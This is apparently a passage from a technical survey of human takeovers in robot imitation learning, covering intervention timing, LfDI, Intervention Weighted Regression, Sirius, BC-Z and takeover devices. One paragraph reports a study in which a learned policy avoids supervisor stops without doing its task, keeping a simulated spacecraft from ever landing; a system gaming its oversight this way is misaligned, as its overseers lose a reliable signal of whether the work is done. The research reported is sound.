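These p-values are probably too small. The 96 in the test statistic is based on 108 independent interventions, but each of the 27 participants contributed four. Someone who tends to step in early probably does so in all four tunnels, so the study contains less independent information than the test assumes. With only five experienced users, one or two unusual people could also have shifted that group's average considerably.

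The beginners responded to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced users gave it more time to recover on its own. When Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each intervention, the robot explored more of the tunnels with help from intermediate and experienced users than with help from beginners. The beginners' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone (p = 0.13). Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, beginners averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediate users 4.2.

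An early takeover therefore isn't necessarily a sign of a good supervisor. But in the tunnel task, a stuck robot only loses time. If Jiang and colleagues analyzed intervention times in seconds, their published statistics imply that individual times typically varied by about 107 seconds around the group averages. A driver who waited that long for a car to correct itself would crash. The patience of experienced users may carry over better to a robot arm that can safely stop than to a car.

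Most participants, especially the beginners, preferred the robot to ask for help, as in robot-gated learning.

### Why late corrections teach the wrong lesson

A late takeover can produce poor training data even if it prevents a crash. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the expert takes over just before the collision, the robot learns to get away from the tree but not to stay on the path, much as in Spencer and colleagues' example of the fork.

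To describe such delays, Zhu and colleagues assume that the expert keeps a mental tally of the novice's recent errors. Each action has a cost $c^*(s,a)$, and the expert takes over when the total over the last $w$ steps exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Suppose a car drifts 10 centimeters farther from its path with every step, and the costs of successive steps are 1, 2, 3 and so on. An attentive expert with a threshold of 10 takes over at the fifth step, when the total cost reaches 15 and the car is half a meter off. A distracted expert with a threshold of 100 takes over at the fourteenth step, when the car is 1.4 meters off. The distracted expert's correction therefore includes no data from the first 1.4 meters of drift. If the total covers only the last few steps, slow drift may never trigger a takeover.

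This model describes tolerance better than reaction time. A single very severe error exceeds any threshold at once, so the model predicts an immediate takeover, but a real driver would need a second or two to react.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. The figure is too hard for people to control, so a trained policy acted as the expert. A program computed the cost from the difference between the expert's and novice's actions. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the program took over.

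| Delay | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 194 |
| Average | 3714 | 310 |
| High | 3343 | 323 |

Reward was about 20% lower with high delay than with low delay. In this test, the harm from late takeovers outweighed any benefit from leading the expert into a wider variety of difficult states. The lowest possible threshold is not necessarily the best, though, because in Spencer and colleagues' simulations a very strict expert left the novice few mistakes to learn from. The Humanoid expert acted consistently and recovered skillfully however late it took over, which people may not manage.

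### Learning from delayed interventions

Zhu and colleagues propose to learn from the novice's behavior before the takeover as well. Expert Intervention Learning already does this by penalizing a fixed number of steps, but with long and variable delays some of those steps were harmless and some of the bad ones came earlier. Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), asks the expert how late each takeover was and uses the answers to estimate which actions caused it. The expert chooses one of four labels:

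| Label | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The novice has made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly |
| 2 | It will crash within 10 steps without help, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear opportunity |
| 3 | The drive will end unless the expert acts immediately |
| 4 | The car has crashed, or the expert can no longer prevent the drive from ending |

The labels replace the threshold $\alpha$, which people would struggle to state as an exact number. The expert can provide the labels right after the takeover or after all the data have been collected.

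LfDI then compares stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover at label 3 and another led to no takeover at label 2, the first was worse, because its total cost exceeded a higher threshold than the one the second stayed below. LfDI can't rank a stretch that led to a takeover at label 1 against one that a distracted expert at label 3 let pass, because either could have the higher total cost. This reasoning assumes that the expert's attention matched the label throughout. If they looked away for a moment, a dangerous stretch could count as a good one.

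A neural network learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action from these comparisons. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the total learned costs of two stretches, the predicted probability that the first is worse is

$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the comparisons. A takeover at the end of a long stretch doesn't show which action was at fault, so the network has to learn this from many overlapping examples. If stretches with a certain swerve keep ending in takeovers and similar stretches without it don't, the swerve gets a high cost.

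The comparisons alone don't determine the costs precisely enough. LfDI therefore also adds random disturbances $\epsilon$ to the expert's recorded actions and trains the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the disturbance. Without this step, the trained novice crashed or left the road in 99% of highway tests.

Finally, a new policy trains from scratch on the loss

$$L_\pi = c(s,\pi(s))^2 + \|\pi(s)-a^*\|^2$$

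plus a standard penalty on large network weights. The second term is ordinary cloning and applies only where the expert acted. The first applies to every recorded state, including those where the novice was driving. In the example of the tree, it can penalize the first turn away from the path even though no expert ever demonstrated the right action there.

### Results with human experts

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests with people in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. The car had to travel as far as possible on a busy four-lane highway, pass through a roundabout or make a left turn across traffic. A drive ended early if the car hit something, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

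| | Distance or task completion: HG-DAgger | LfDI | Share of drives ending early: HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 510 | 928 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Roundabout | 61% | 72% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Intersection | 52% | 51% | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The improvement was large on the highway and small at the intersection, where other cars often crashed into each other and blocked the road. The highway data also contained the most takeovers, more than 2,200, so LfDI had more delay labels to learn from.

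Part of LfDI's advantage on the highway came from extra data, collected on drives without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically received label 4. Without these drives, 50% of its tests ended early, still far fewer than HG-DAgger's 85%. Label quality also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' answers with the delay level they had asked the experts to aim for, the share of tests that ended early rose to 58%.

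Zhu and colleagues told the experts how tolerant to be on each drive and raised the target as the novice improved, which limits what the experiment can show about natural delays. Some of the lateness was unintended, but the data don't show how late people would have been without these instructions. They also don't state how many people took part.

In Humanoid, LfDI achieved a reward of 3863 on the high-delay data, compared with 3344 for HG-DAgger. Plain HG-DAgger with prompt takeovers reached 4165, so LfDI made up about 63% of the difference between high and low delay. Making takeovers faster, where possible, may help more than a better method of learning from slow ones. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), which works on takeover timing in a robot-gated system, also calls timing a key factor in the quality of supervision.

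### Other ways to allow for delay

Some systems record only that a person stopped the robot. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study emergency stops in simulation, including some with a human reaction delay. They argue that a policy can often avoid being stopped without doing its task. In one example, a supervisor stops a simulated spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF, an existing method that learns only to avoid interventions, kept the craft away from the ground and never landed it.

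RIFT gives the robot a penalty of 1 for every stop and a further penalty for departing from its starting policy. If the robot could already roughly manage a landing under that policy, it keeps trying to land after training but avoids the fast descents. RIFT improved the starting policy across a wide range of stopping rules, whereas RLIF did well only when the stops were highly informative. Penalizing departures from the existing policy in a similar way could help HG-DAgger when takeovers are late or rare, but it would also preserve mistakes that the expert never noticed.

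Another option is to extend the correction back in time. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) adapted a cruise control system to individual drivers, using the pedal presses that overrode it. The researchers assume that drivers respond late and overreact, so their algorithm stretches each correction backward by half its length, up to 3 seconds, and then averages the driver's speed with the system's original speed. If a driver accelerates between the 100-meter and 140-meter marks of a route, the stretched correction begins at 80 meters. Where the original speed was 50 km/h and the stretched correction has 60, the new target is 55, before some final smoothing.

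In a driving simulator, 43 people covered the same route repeatedly. They were more satisfied with the adaptive system than with the original and overrode it less often. The study compared the whole adaptive system with one that didn't adapt, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of moving the corrections.

This works for cruise control because a speed that suits one point on the road usually suits a point 20 meters earlier. But a sharp turn that avoids a tree at the last moment would be the wrong steering action several seconds earlier, when a slight correction would have been enough. To record that correction, the expert needs to act in the earlier state, for example after the system returns the robot to it.

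## Smartphone takeovers in insertion tasks: Intervention Weighted Regression

A robot arm can usually stop in the middle of a task without causing an accident, so its supervisor has more time to think than a driver does. But an arm is harder to control by hand than a car, and many of its tasks require more precision. In 2020, Mandlekar and colleagues adapted human takeovers to these conditions with a system that let people supervise a simulated arm over the internet and correct it by moving a smartphone. Their training method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps the robot samples that HG-DAgger discards and gives the corrections extra weight.

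### From steering to insertion

A driver controls only steering and speed, but a gripper has six degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation about three), so each DAgger label would contain six numbers, plus the command to open or close the gripper. A single attempt at the 30-second task needs 600 labels, or 3,600 numbers without the open and close commands. Laskey and colleagues' students gave unreliable labels even for an arm that only pushed objects around. During a takeover, the software records the person's commands as they move the arm, so 600 labels take 30 seconds.

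Insertion also tolerates less error than lane keeping. HG-DAgger's car had 2.25 meters to spare when it passed an obstacle, and many different steering angles would have kept it on the road. When a robot puts a pod into a coffee machine, only a narrow range of motions gets the pod into its holder, and a small deviation makes it hit the rim. Mandlekar and colleagues call such stages bottlenecks. Even a novice that gets through each of three bottlenecks 80% of the time completes the whole task only 51% of the time, if the outcomes are independent.

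Intervention Weighted Regression is based on the expectation that people will take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. If so, the timing of a takeover shows where the bottleneck is, and the correction shows how to get past it. The method therefore gives corrections extra weight.

### Taking over with a phone

The system extends RoboTurk, a platform for collecting robot demonstrations from remote operators. A server runs the simulation and streams video of the robot to the operator's web browser. The operator holds a smartphone, which tracks its own motion. Tapping one button pauses or resumes the novice, and holding down another gives the operator control of the arm.

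While the operator holds the button, the phone's movements become relative pose commands, which change the gripper's position and orientation from their current values. If the operator twists the phone by 10 degrees, the gripper rotates by 10 degrees. With absolute commands, the gripper would jump at the takeover unless the phone's pose already matched the gripper's.

The pause button gives the operator time to plan a correction, which the expert in a moving car doesn't have, but it doesn't help the operator notice a mistake sooner. If the operator takes 250 milliseconds to react, a novice running at 20 commands a second carries out five commands in that time, and any delay in the video increases that number.

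### The argument for keeping robot samples

Mandlekar and colleagues object that a novice retrained without the robot samples may behave differently from the previous one and make different mistakes. Suppose a novice always approaches the coffee machine from the right and gets stuck at the rim, where the operator takes over. The correction shows how to insert the pod from that position. If the next novice approaches from the left, it may never reach a state where the correction applies. Training on the robot samples as well makes the new novice more likely to approach from the right again, where it can use the correction.

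They support this with an argument from reinforcement learning, in which the operator and the training algorithm take turns improving the same objective. In this account, the operator intervenes in such a way that the recorded attempts follow the distribution

$$q = \arg\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log R(\tau)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_{\pi_\theta}\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete attempt, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $p_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of attempts the current novice would make alone. The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from that distribution. An operator who maximizes this expression changes the novice's behavior only as much as needed to make the attempts succeed. The algorithm then trains the next novice by cloning the resulting attempts. Dropping the robot samples removes the part of the data that keeps $q$ close to the novice's own behavior.

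The argument gives a possible reason for keeping robot samples, but it depends on operators intervening in this way, which the experiments don't test. It also doesn't determine how much weight each kind of sample should get.

### Equal batches

IWR stores corrections in one dataset, $\mathcal{D}_I$, and robot samples in another, $\mathcal{D}_R$. At each training step it draws the same number of samples from both and minimizes the sum of two cloning losses:

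$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_I}\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_R}\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2$$

With 1,000 correction samples and 9,000 robot samples, uniform sampling would fill only 10% of an average batch with corrections. IWR raises this to 50%. Any one correction sample then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of filling a given place in the batch, compared with 1 in 18,000 for a robot sample. Each correction sample therefore counts nine times as much:

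$$\alpha = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_R|}{|\mathcal{D}_I|} = \frac{9{,}000}{1{,}000} = 9$$

The weight adjusts automatically as the novice improves. If a later dataset contains 1,000 correction samples for every 30,000 robot samples, $\alpha$ rises to 30. This keeps the novice's actions from outweighing the corrections, but it also gives more weight to any clumsy movement the operator made. Mandlekar and colleagues chose equal shares because this worked well across their datasets without further tuning.

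### Threading and making coffee

The IWR experiments used two tasks with a simulated Sawyer arm. In the threading task, the arm had to pick up a wooden rod and insert it into a ring that moved easily if the rod bumped it. Grasping and insertion were the two bottlenecks. In the coffee task, the three bottlenecks were grasping a pod, inserting it into the machine and closing the lid. The simulator placed the rod, ring and pod at random for each attempt.

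One operator supervised the threading task and three supervised the coffee task. Each operator started with 30 full demonstrations and a novice trained on them, then completed three rounds of corrections for every takeover method. A round ended when its correction samples reached about a third of the number in the initial demonstrations, so three rounds produced about as many samples as the demonstrations. For comparison, the operators also recorded an equal amount of additional full demonstrations.

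The table gives success rates in percent. "Unbalanced" training keeps the robot samples, as IWR does, but samples uniformly from all the data.

| | Threading: rounds 1, 2, 3 | Coffee machine: rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting novice | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 57.3, 62.7, 75.3 | 70.2, 71.1, 69.6 |
| Unbalanced | 76.0, 72.0, 74.7 | – |
| IWR | 84.0, 90.7, 87.3 | 79.6, 79.5, 87.5 |

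Corrections did not always help more than additional full demonstrations. On the threading task, HG-DAgger finished slightly behind the novice trained on additional demonstrations, and after the first round it was no better than the starting novice. On the coffee task, it beat additional demonstrations by about 5 points, which is small compared with the variation between results. IWR beat additional demonstrations by more than 10 points on threading and more than 20 on coffee.

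As in the HG-DAgger experiments, this comparison equalizes the amount of human control but not the operator's time. At 20 commands a second, the operator spends 50 seconds recording 1,000 correction samples and seven and a half minutes watching the robot produce the other 9,000.

IWR finished 12 points ahead of HG-DAgger on the threading task. With three training runs per method, that difference could be chance (a t-test on the published averages and spreads gives p ≈ 0.11). But IWR led by 27 and 28 points in the first two rounds, and it led in every round of the coffee task. The success rates for all methods are somewhat optimistic because Mandlekar and colleagues tested many saved versions of each novice, with 50 attempts per version, and reported the best.

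### Separating the two changes

Unlike HG-DAgger, IWR keeps robot samples and balances the batches. A version that keeps the samples without balancing helps separate the effects of these two changes, especially because Mandlekar and colleagues also retrained each method on the threading data collected with the other methods. The table gives the resulting success rates in percent.

| Method used to collect the data | Trained with HG-DAgger | Trained unbalanced | Trained with IWR |
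|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| Unbalanced | 72.0 | 74.7 | 84.7 |
| IWR | 81.3 | 86.0 | 87.3 |

Averaged over the three datasets, adding the robot samples raised success by 4 points, and balancing raised it by another 6. The individual differences are uncertain, but all are positive. The results also suggest that HG-DAgger's corrections were good enough to train on. On the coffee task, too, IWR reached 85.6% using HG-DAgger's data, while HG-DAgger reached 71.6% using IWR's.

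The same experiments suggest that repeated rounds matter more in longer tasks. When one operator collected all the corrections in a single large round, success on the threading task hardly changed, but on the coffee task it was about 7 points lower. If the novice fails at the first bottleneck, the operator has little chance to see how it would handle later ones.

The researchers ran all of these tests in simulation because pandemic restrictions kept them away from their physical robots. The simulator also gave the novice the exact positions of the objects. A physical robot would have to estimate these positions from camera images, and an error of a few millimeters can make an insertion fail.

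### Sirius: not all robot samples are equal

IWR keeps the robot samples from just before a takeover, so it trains the novice to repeat the mistakes that made the operator step in. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Robot Learning on the Job* with a system called Sirius. It divides the data into demonstrations, corrections, samples from just before a takeover, and all other robot samples. Corrections make up 50% of the training data, as in IWR. Samples from just before a takeover get no weight, demonstrations keep their original share, and the other robot samples make up the rest.

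If a class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and should have a share $P^*(c)$ in training, each of its samples gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

The following example has 10,000 samples, again including 1,000 corrections. The IWR column follows Liu and colleagues' description of the method, in which corrections fill one half and demonstrations and robot samples share the other.

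| | Samples | Share under IWR | Share under Sirius | Weight under Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 11% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a takeover | 600 | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot samples | 6,400 | 36% | 30% | 0.47 |

Sirius excludes the last 15 robot samples before each takeover, which matches the operator's observed average reaction time of 2 seconds. Expert Intervention Learning also uses a fixed window but penalizes the novice for the samples in it, while Sirius only ignores them.

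Sirius used camera images and ran both in simulation and on a physical arm. A SpaceMouse, which is a desktop controller, replaced the phone. The physical tasks were inserting gears and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. Liu and colleagues report that Sirius did better than IWR on all four tasks, and that it beat the success rates of the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the physical arm. The physical results come from one operator and one training run per method, with 32 test attempts.

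They also varied the share of corrections on the two simulated tasks. Success was highest when corrections made up 50% and fell when the share was smaller or larger. The largest possible share left only demonstrations and corrections, as in HG-DAgger, with no robot samples. This supports keeping some robot samples, but not necessarily all. In another test, Sirius stored only 500 attempts, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. It did at least as well as with the full collection, which had grown to more than 3,000 attempts on one of the tasks, and training converged about twice as fast.

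### Sampling in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems still use equal sampling. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fills half of each batch with corrections and half with the robot's successful unaided attempts. The stated reasons are much the same as for IWR: training on corrections alone would overfit to a few states, and the robot samples preserve what the policy can already do. *RoboPocket* (2026), a phone-based system for collecting corrective demonstrations without a robot, uses half original demonstrations and half new data. *Res-HIL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, draws equally from separate stores of human data and online experience.

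Other systems weight individual samples. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, gives corrections the highest weight and gradually reduces the weight of robot samples to zero over the five seconds before a takeover. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate how much each robot action helped, and gives failed robot samples no weight.

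Some recent work also still uses HG-DAgger's original data selection. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes an HG-DAgger variant that keeps only corrections from successful attempts, adds them to the demonstrations and weights every sample equally. The multi-robot version in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) stores complete attempts but trains only on the human-controlled parts. It also leaves out some human actions close to the takeover, where operators may hesitate or move abruptly.

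In *Pixel-UMI*, the most direct recent test of keeping robot samples, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) taught a physical two-armed robot to fold a box and hang up a jacket. After two rounds of corrections, training on complete attempts gave average task progress of 79.8%, compared with 69.8% for training on only the human-controlled parts of the same attempts. Both versions also used the original human demonstrations and sampled uniformly, so balancing can't explain the difference. However, the advantage after the first round was only 3 points, and each result is based on 20 test attempts per task.

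Balancing without robot samples can even hurt performance. Fang and colleagues tested an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections on three two-armed tasks. On two of them, it performed worse than training on demonstrations alone, which they attribute to overemphasizing the states where people intervened.

Robot samples are also less useful when the novice is poor. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) started with a novice that couldn't fit a block through a matching hole, and retrained it without any full demonstrations. HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius all struggled to improve it over six rounds of three attempts each. Their method, *MILE*, reached 80% success after four rounds. It models the person's decision to step in, treating a takeover as more likely the more the person prefers their own action to the one they expect from the robot, and it doesn't train the novice to copy its own actions when nobody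 intervenes.

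## Headset takeovers across 100 household tasks: BC-Z

Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR in simulation, with a separate novice for each task. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) used human takeovers on physical robots to train a single policy for 100 tasks, such as putting a bottle in a bowl, wiping a tray with a towel and stacking cups. Its success rates are now dated. *Turning Failures into Training Data Expert Intervention for VLA Fine-tuning* reports that a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's generalist GR00T policy has since reached 93% on one team's task, and LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics* describes a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts with 90% success. BC-Z is still useful because it compares HG-DAgger data with ordinary demonstrations and uses the intervention rate to track a novice's progress.

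### Collecting the data

The operator stands behind the robot, watches it directly and holds two virtual-reality controllers. A headset plugged into the robot's computer only tracks the controllers. While the novice is running, the operator can take over by squeezing the clutch, a button on the right-hand controller. The arm then follows the operator's hand until they release the button, which returns control to the novice.

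Operators first recorded 11,108 full demonstrations, and Jang and colleagues trained a novice on them. The operators then supervised the novice, taking over when it was about to do something unsafe or seemed unlikely to finish the task. This added 14,769 episodes over 16 rounds, and each round used the newest novice, trained on all the data so far. In total, 7 operators recorded 25,877 episodes on 12 robots over five months, using 125 hours of robot time, or about 17 seconds per episode.

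Jang and colleagues chose takeovers because they consider ordinary DAgger notoriously difficult to apply to robot arms. They also tried to get recoveries into the data by adding random disturbances to the operators' commands during demonstrations, but this made the tasks harder to demonstrate.

The software chose a task at random for each episode. When operators chose for themselves, they favored tasks that were easy given where the objects lay. A novice trained on such data could learn to guess the task from the scene and ignore the command.

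### What went into training

The novice received a camera image and a command, and ten times a second it output a change in the gripper's position and rotation and how far the gripper should close. At first, each training label was the arm's movement to the next recorded position, but these movements were so small that the novice learned to move slowly and hesitantly. Jang and colleagues therefore used the movement to the first later step at which the arm or gripper had moved by more than a set amount. This raised success at putting a bottle in a ceramic bowl from 3% to 45%.

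Looking ahead can mix some of the novice's movement into the label for an operator's last step if the operator lets go of the clutch just before the arm has moved far enough. Jang and colleagues also discarded labels where neither the arm nor the gripper moved, so an operator who takes over and pauses to think doesn't teach the novice to pause.

It is unclear whether BC-Z's training included the robot samples, which HG-DAgger discards and IWR keeps, so BC-Z is not evidence for or against keeping them. The paper calls its training data "expert data", which suggests only human actions. But it also counts whole supervised episodes as demonstrations, and its pseudocode has no step that removes the novice's actions. The appendices don't resolve this. According to TensorFlow's documentation, every step in the released dataset has a label for whether the action came from the policy or the operator,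 so the team recorded both kinds and could have trained on either. The released data also contain 39,350 training episodes, far more than the paper describes, so they don't show exactly what the novice learned from.

### A comparison at equal numbers of episodes

To test whether takeovers help, Jang and colleagues trained one model only on full demonstrations and another on the same number of episodes, half of them full demonstrations and half collected with HG-DAgger. They tested both models on the bottle task alone and on a group of eight training tasks that includes it, along with tasks such as picking up a cup, pushing an eraser across the table and putting a pepper in a cup. The table gives success rates, with the published standard deviations in brackets.

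| Training data | Bottle in bowl | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations only | 27% (5.2) | 23% (4.2) |
| Half demonstrations, half HG-DAgger | 53% (5.8) | 47% (5.2) |

In *Can Robots Follow Instructions for New Tasks?*, a post on Google's research blog, Finn and Jang (2022) describe this as a twofold improvement.

The paper doesn't state the number of test attempts, but the standard deviations make it possible to estimate it. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ attempts, the usual formula is

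$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Elsewhere in the paper, a success rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 15.8 points, which is what the binomial formula gives for ten attempts. If the same formula applies here, each model made about 73 attempts at the bottle task and 90 to 100 at the eight tasks combined, or about 12 per task. The 95% confidence intervals are then 11 to 41 points for the 26-point difference on the bottle task and 11 to 37 points for the 24-point difference on the eight tasks, so luck in the test attempts is unlikely to explain either difference.

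These intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because both columns come from the same two models, one for each dataset. Jang and colleagues report elsewhere that models with similar errors on held-out data could differ greatly in task success, so retraining might have produced a noticeably smaller or larger gap.

BC-Z compares equal numbers of episodes, which accounts for the time an expert spends watching the novice, unlike the equal numbers of labels in the HG-DAgger experiments. The BC-Z operator is present for the whole episode, whether demonstrating or supervising. If the two kinds of episode last about equally long, the dataset with takeovers produced twice the success rate for about the same amount of operator time.

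But the comparison leaves out some of the work behind the HG-DAgger episodes. A takeover in the sixteenth round corrects a novice trained on the data from all previous rounds, and the paper doesn't state which rounds the episodes came from. If many came from late rounds, a team starting from scratch with the same number of episodes might gain less. Operators also had more practice by then, which could have made their episodes better examples.

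The results also suggest that the mixture of data mattered more than the amount, at least for these tasks. Each dataset in the comparison had at most 11,108 episodes, since there were only that many full demonstrations. Yet a model trained on all 25,877 episodes did about as well as the one trained on the mixture. With a number to identify each task, it reached 45% on the bottle task and averaged 48% on the eight tasks. With language commands, it reached 52% on the bottle task and averaged 42% on the eight. Many of the extra episodes were probably for other tasks, though, so more corrections might still have helped.

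### The intervention rate as a live measure

Testing all 100 tasks ten times in each of 16 rounds would take 16,000 attempts, more than all the HG-DAgger episodes combined. Jang and colleagues therefore tracked the novice's performance during data collection by its intervention rate, the average number of interventions per episode.

Jang and colleagues plotted the intervention rate against the success rate for the policies they used during collection. Policies that needed fewer interventions succeeded more often, and the researchers conclude that the intervention rate can serve as a live indicator of performance.

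However, an episode counted as a success only if the novice completed it without an intervention, so the two measures overlap by definition. Suppose that operators took over at random moments, regardless of what the novice was doing, with an average of $m$ interventions per episode. The share of episodes without any would be

$$e^{-m}$$

which is 61% for $m = 0.5$, 37% for $m = 1$ and 14% for $m = 2$. Success could not exceed these values. The plot could therefore slope downward even if takeovers had nothing to do with the quality of the novice. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the intervention rate with success in separate tests, where nobody intervenes.

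A change in operators' habits can also shift both measures while the novice stays the same. Suppose a novice would complete 60 of 100 episodes alone. A patient operator who takes over once in each of the other 40 produces 0.4 interventions per episode and a 60% success rate. A cautious operator who also takes over once in 20 of the episodes the novice would have completed produces 0.6 interventions per episode and a 40% success rate. If a team replaced the cautious operator with the patient one between rounds, the novice's success rate would appear to rise by 20 points.

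Something similar could happen gradually with the same operators. BC-Z's seven operators worked with the robots for five months, and in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment, people with more robot experience waited longer before stepping in. If the operators learned to wait or came to trust the novice, the intervention rate would fall even if the novice had not improved. They might also change when they hand back control. Letting go after each small correction and soon having to take over again adds several interventions to the count, while keeping control until the end of the task adds only one.

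BC-Z chose tasks at random, so operators couldn't lower the intervention rate by picking easy ones. A team could control for changes in operators' habits by running an old novice alongside the new one, in random order and without telling the operator which one was running. If the old novice's intervention rate also fell over the months, the operators' habits would have changed.

### The unseen tasks

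BC-Z is best known for averaging 44% success on 24 tasks for which the robot had no demonstrations. Jang and colleagues used one set of objects for 21 of the training tasks and a different set for the other 79. Most of the unseen tasks, such as putting grapes in a ceramic bowl, combined objects from both sets, so the novice had never trained on these objects together.

The 44% average covers only the tasks on which the robot succeeded at least once. Across all 28 unseen tasks in the published results, the average was 38% with one unrelated object on the table. With four or five, it was 32%, and the robot never succeeded on eight of the tasks.

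How much HG-DAgger contributed to this is unknown, because Jang and colleagues compared it with full demonstrations only on training tasks. The evidence that training on many tasks matters is stronger. A policy trained only on the bottle task, with 1,000 demonstrations, succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 45% to 52% for the policies trained on all tasks. For four of the unseen tasks, Jang and colleagues collected more than 300 demonstrations each, including takeovers, and trained a separate policy for each. All four policies failed completely, while the multi-task policy, which had no demonstrations of these tasks, averaged 60% success on them with one unrelated object on the table.

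BC-Z attributes the failure of single-task training to the variety of robots, backgrounds and objects. In a simulated version of the bottle task, 37 demonstrations were enough for 97% success when the objects always started in the same place. With random starting positions, 40 demonstrations gave only 56% success.

The form of the command also affected success. BC-Z used a language model already trained on ordinary text to turn each command into a list of 512 numbers, which allowed the novice to respond to new combinations of familiar words. When the command was a video of a person doing the task, success on the unseen tasks fell to 4%. On the training tasks, language commands did no better than giving each task a number (40% against 42%), but the novice can't use a number to identify a task it wasn't trained on.

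The language-conditioned novice's success rate was only moderately lower on unseen tasks (32%) than on training tasks (40%), so much of the difficulty was in controlling the arm rather than understanding the command. The novice usually moved toward the right objects and then failed in the last centimeter, for example by not closing the gripper, not letting go or narrowly missing the target. Mandlekar and colleagues give extra weight to corrections at bottlenecks like these. BC-Z doesn't include such weighting in its pseudocode or test whether it would have helped.

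## Takeover devices and the corrections they record

A demonstration starts with the robot at rest in a familiar pose, and the person decides every movement. In a takeover, the person gains control in the middle of a movement, from a pose the novice policy reached, perhaps while the gripper is pressing on something. Their first moments of control are often clumsy, and the system records them as examples for the novice to imitate. How clumsy they are depends partly on the device.

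### Relative commands and leader arms

Mandlekar and colleagues' phone, the SpaceMouse and VR controllers with a clutch button like BC-Z's can all send relative commands, which tell the gripper how to move from wherever it is. Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, describe how this works for a VR controller. When the operator presses a button, the software stores the current poses of the hand and the gripper. It then measures the hand's rotation from the stored pose, and moves the gripper at each step by

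$$a_t = \alpha\,(P_t - P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the position of the hand and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the hand moves 2 cm to the left, the gripper moves 1 cm to the left, wherever the hand was when the operator pressed the button. A SpaceMouse, which is a knob that the operator pushes, tilts and twists, needs no stored pose. At rest it commands no movement, and pushing it further moves the gripper faster.

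These devices control only the gripper, and software works out the angles of the arm's joints. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, object that this hides the robot's joint limits from the operator, who also can't feel what the robot is touching. *Q-OIL* (2026) simplifies the controls further to make timely and consistent takeovers easier. People correct a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse that can move, open and close the gripper but not rotate it. The corrections therefore contain no rotations and can't teach a novice to tilt the gripper.

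A leader arm is a hand-held replica of the robot arm. The robot copies the angle of each joint, so the operator controls the whole arm and feels how far each joint can turn. But these angles are absolute. If the operator takes over when one joint of the leader is 20 degrees out of line with the same joint on the robot, the first command turns the robot's joint by 20 degrees, although the operator hasn't moved. RoboCopilot's robot arm reaches 57 cm, so a 20-degree jump at the shoulder would swing the outstretched gripper by about 20 cm. Limiting the joint's speed would make this movement less violent, but the gripper would still end up in the wrong place. The training data would also contain a large movement that nobody intended, in the kind of state where the novice needs a good example.

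The two arms therefore have to be in matching poses before the operator takes over. Motors can keep the leader arm aligned with the robot, or the operator can align it by eye. Software can also blend gradually from the policy's commands to the operator's.

### RoboCopilot: a leader that follows the robot

RoboCopilot's robot has two seven-joint arms on a wheeled base. Its leader arms are about 70% as large and weigh 2.6 kg each, so motors offset their weight to reduce fatigue. Each ends in a VR controller that serves as a handle with buttons. During a takeover, the motors on both sides respond to the mismatch $e$, which is the angle of a joint on the leader minus the angle of the same joint on the robot:

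$$\tau_{\text{leader}} = -\left(\alpha K_p\, e + \beta K_d\, \dot{e}\right)$$

$$\tau_{\text{robot}} = K_p\, e + K_d\, \dot{e}$$

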